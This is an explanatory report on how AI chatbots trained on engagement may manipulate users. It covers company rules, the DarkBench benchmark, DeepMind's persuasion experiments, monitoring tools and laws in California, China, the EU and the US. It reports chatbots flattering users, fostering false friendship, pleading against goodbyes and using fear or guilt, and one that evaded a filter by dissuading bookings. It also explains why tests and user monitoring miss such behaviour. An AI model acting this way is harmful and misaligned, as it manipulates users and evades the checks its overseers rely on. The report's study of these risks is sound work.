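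### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Neither users nor outside developers can override its "root" rules. One of these forbids the assistant from adopting goals of its own, such as earning revenue for OpenAI. Another forbids any relationship that undermines "the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user mentions feeling lonely, and the assistant breaks this rule by replying that it wishes it could hold the user. A further section forbids steering users towards an agenda through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts.

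These rules apply to the assistant's behaviour, not to what OpenAI rewards in training.

OpenAI later made promises about its own conduct. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published in January 2026, said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explained that the Spec also contains commitments about the aims of training, including one to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

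OpenAI's January promise comes closer than anything else in these documents to limiting the training objective, but the limit is loose. OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and it has not said how it measures this. Time is also only one measure of engagement, so a company could keep the promise and still choose the candidate model that brings people back on the most days. Unnamed employees say OpenAI chose version HH this way.

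Keeping such promises can conflict with a company's commercial interests. Platformer reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic in 2025 reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the second half of the year looking for ways to raise it again without bringing the flattery back. OpenAI can also change its rules at any time. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that commercial incentives could eventually erode the early safeguards around advertising, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*.

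On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the most basic commitments, the "red lines", unchanged. These include a promise not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

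A new passage criticises models that optimise for immediate approval. Under it, the model should consider how users might respond with more information or time to think, but should not treat its guess as their decision. Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between impulsive and reflective selves raises the same issue. The passage does not specify what OpenAI should reward in training.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the update also removed most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. This is harmless for bullet points, but less clearly harmless for warmth and praise.

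OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. To measure the gap, the company released a set of test scenarios, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The set is meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. This is a sensible way to find rules that a model breaks often, but it will rarely detect one that a model breaks only with certain users.

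OpenAI has also changed its training to address emotional reliance, which it now treats as a safety risk. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* says the company trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage exclusive attachment, using definitions that clinicians helped to write. In August 2026 it launched a version for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that this proves the company could remove such behaviour for adults too and chooses not to. The launch does show that OpenAI can restrict the behaviour, but the company may have judged that adults should be free to ask for affectionate role-play.

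### What other developers have written

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company writes that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement, and should not try to increase their reliance on it unless they would endorse that reliance on reflection. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion. The constitution also forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should take that as a warning sign.

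Anthropic's constitution, like OpenAI's rules, mostly describes desired behaviour. But Anthropic says it also uses the constitution to produce training examples and rank possible replies, so it shapes part of the training signal. Neither company publishes its full list of reward signals or their weights, so readers cannot check whether another signal, such as user ratings, rewards conflicting behaviour.

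Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks from advanced models, has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025. It addresses how effectively a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but does not limit training on engagement. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Meta, by contrast, names engagement as the goal in its published account of its AI characters.

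### DarkBench: looking for bad replies

Tests can show whether a model follows such rules. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that work against the user. It covers six:

- *brand bias*, which means favouring the developer's own products
- *user retention*, which means encouraging a false sense of friendship
- *sycophancy*
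- *anthropomorphism*, which means implying human feelings or experiences
- *harmful generation*
- *sneaking*, which means changing what a text says when asked only to rephrase it

The researchers used 660 prompts, each meant to draw out one pattern, and had other language models judge the replies. They tested 14 models from five companies and found the targeted pattern in 48% of conversations. Rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. One of Meta's Llama 3 models showed the user retention pattern in 97% of the conversations that tested for it.

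The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke manipulation, so these figures don't mean that half of ordinary chats contain it. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. A chatbot might count as retaining a lonely user for agreeing to be their friend, even if it never objects when they say goodbye. The benchmark is most useful for comparing models or checking whether a new version is worse than the last.

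DarkBench also doesn't measure whether a reply influences anyone. Akbulut and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks are inadequate because manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their mind.

### Google DeepMind: measuring the effect on people

In their own evaluation, the researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies. Participants in Britain, the United States and India first rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two chatted with Gemini for at least five turns, without knowing that it had a goal, such as getting them to choose the riskier of two funds. For one of these chat groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people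 or make things up.

Participants then rated their view again and made decisions that seemed to have real consequences. For example, they could sign a petition, or give up part of their bonus to invest in a fund or try a supplement. The funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

The model was most effective on finance, where both chat groups were more likely than card readers to reverse their view and to stake their bonus. On public policy, both chat groups were more likely to change their views and sign a petition, but no more likely to donate money. On health, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training on medical topics may have made it dull to talk to, and participants found it more repetitive on health. Results in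 India usually differed from those in the two Western countries.

An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet people did not change their views on policy significantly more when the model was told to manipulate than when it had only a goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on other groups with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

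The comparison with cards measures all persuasion, honest or not, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy. Part of the effect may come from good arguments or from being able to ask questions. The chatbot's goals also came from instructions, not from engagement training. The researchers list companionship, romance and highly personalised attempts to influence vulnerable people as subjects for future work.

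### What the tests would miss

DarkBench's fixed prompts and the standard tests that Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots don't indicate which users are gameable. An experiment with real people includes different kinds of users, but it can still miss a rare kind.

Suppose 2% of people are gameable, and an evaluation is the size of DeepMind's, with about 1,120 people per group in each subject area. Each group then has about 22 gameable people. If 30% of people normally change their minds, and the chatbot changes the mind of every gameable person, the group's rate rises only to 31.4%. The margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 3.8 points, so the 1.4-point rise would be too small to detect reliably. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 17,000 people per group.

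Testers who suspect which users are at risk can improve their tests by sending the same message with different notes about the user, then reporting the result for the worst-treated group instead of the average. Jiang, Li and colleagues used a similar method, changing one sentence, and found pressure on customers who were short of money.

Without such a suspicion, the best evidence is probably real conversations. If a chatbot manipulates in 2% of them, a random sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. If it manipulates in 0.1%, the sample must be about 3,000 for the same chance. A company or regulator with access to logs could review that many, but the check only works if the reviewers recognise manipulation.

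Users often don't notice when a chatbot is manipulating them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that monitors a conversation and warns the user about dark patterns. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a partly manipulative script. Four fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Sycophancy was the hardest pattern to notice. Participants flagged it only 4% of the time, and followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of those cases.

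Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation lowered the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, though the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had about 30 people. Neither asking people to write a response to the warning nor briefing them beforehand gave a clear extra benefit. The warnings did not make people report more awareness of manipulation, so a regulator that waits for complaints could miss most of the manipulation.

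### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is artificial. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

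An earlier version would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed this requirement before passage. It would have been hard to reconcile with a reward model like Chai's, which selected replies because they were likely to get a response. The final law permits such a model if the operator meets the duties on disclosure, self-harm and minors.

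Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably behave in certain harmful ways, such as putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

### China's draft measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI for comment on 27 December 2025. They would forbid providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to take a break. Emotional companion services would have to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. The guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes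 that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would be an obvious test of the rule against obstruction.

The draft would also require providers to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations. This is the most direct control on user signals in any of these laws, but a company with consent could still train on engagement. Only the final measures bind companies, though the draft shows what the regulator wanted to control.

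### The European Union's ban on manipulative techniques

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion provision covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

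The article could still apply to a company whose chatbot learned manipulation by accident. Although it uses the word "purposefully", it also covers effects, and the European Commission accepted in its guidelines of February 2025 that a system can learn such techniques without anyone intending it, for example by gaming human feedback. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. Losing an hour a day to a chatbot that pleads with the user to stay may not qualify, and isolation that builds up over a year is difficult to trace to any one decision.

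The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of this gap, because it is meant to address addictive design and dark patterns in consumer products generally. The Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree to it, so new duties are unlikely to apply for some years.

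### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal law on engagement training, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. It issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

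The second inquiry is closer to enforcement. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. According to CBS News, the FTC sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas do not establish that either company did anything wrong, or that the FTC is examining how they train on user signals.

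Consumer law could give voluntary promises some legal force. If a company tells the public that it does not optimise for time spent, but its internal records show that it trained its chatbot with a reward for longer sessions, a regulator could argue that the statement was deceptive without having to show that the chatbot manipulated anyone. This argument would not apply to a company that promised nothing, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep public commitments vague.

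| Rule | What it reaches | Evidence that could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise on time spent, through consumer law | Training signal | Reward signals, their weights and the reasons for choosing a version |
| SB 243 as passed | Design and replies about self-harm | Test accounts and the operator's written procedure |
| The engagement clause removed from SB 243 | Design and behaviour | The same prompts before and after engagement training |
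| China's draft | Design goals, exits and consent for training data | Internal plans, repeated goodbyes and consent records |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Behaviour together with harm | Experiments showing distorted decisions, and evidence of likely serious harm |

The breaches that are easiest to prove have the least to do with how a chatbot is trained. Anyone can open an account and check whether a break reminder appears after three hours, but only insiders can say why a company chose one model over another.

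### Objections from industry and free-speech law

Technology companies object that a rule against encouraging engagement would restrict good products as well as bad ones. The objection is fair for the clause that California dropped. A language tutor that urges a pupil to practise every day encourages increased usage, and most pupils would be grateful. A rule could avoid this by naming particular methods, as China's draft does with obstructed exits. But a company could obey such a rule and still train on the same signal, which might produce a method the rule doesn't name. Williams and colleagues saw this happen when their filter stopped false bookings and the chatbot began talking people out of booking.

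A different approach would require companies to measure users' welfare whenever they test engagement, for instance with a survey like the one Meta could have added to its live tests. Such a rule would not ban anything, but it would make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. How well it worked would depend on whether they asked good questions.

Free speech is the main constitutional obstacle to restricting engagement training in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as protected expression, but expressly left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond solely to how users behave online. A reward model trained only on return visits looks more like one of those algorithms, although a chatbot also writes the words it shows. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a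 teenager's death, was not prepared at that stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. Neither ruling settles whether a state can restrict engagement training.

How a rule is written probably affects how easily it can be defended. A ban on chatbots expressing affection would be hard to defend because it restricts particular messages, including ones that adults have asked to hear. A ban on using session length as a training reward leaves the company free to write any message. Its defenders could call it a rule about conduct rather than speech, though companies would answer that choosing what to train on is part of deciding what to say.

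A rule of that kind would require someone to inspect the training. A regulator can read records of the reward signals in confidence, as the FTC does when it orders companies to hand over documents, so companies would not have to publish them. Companies can fairly object that publication would help competitors and teach people to exploit the system.
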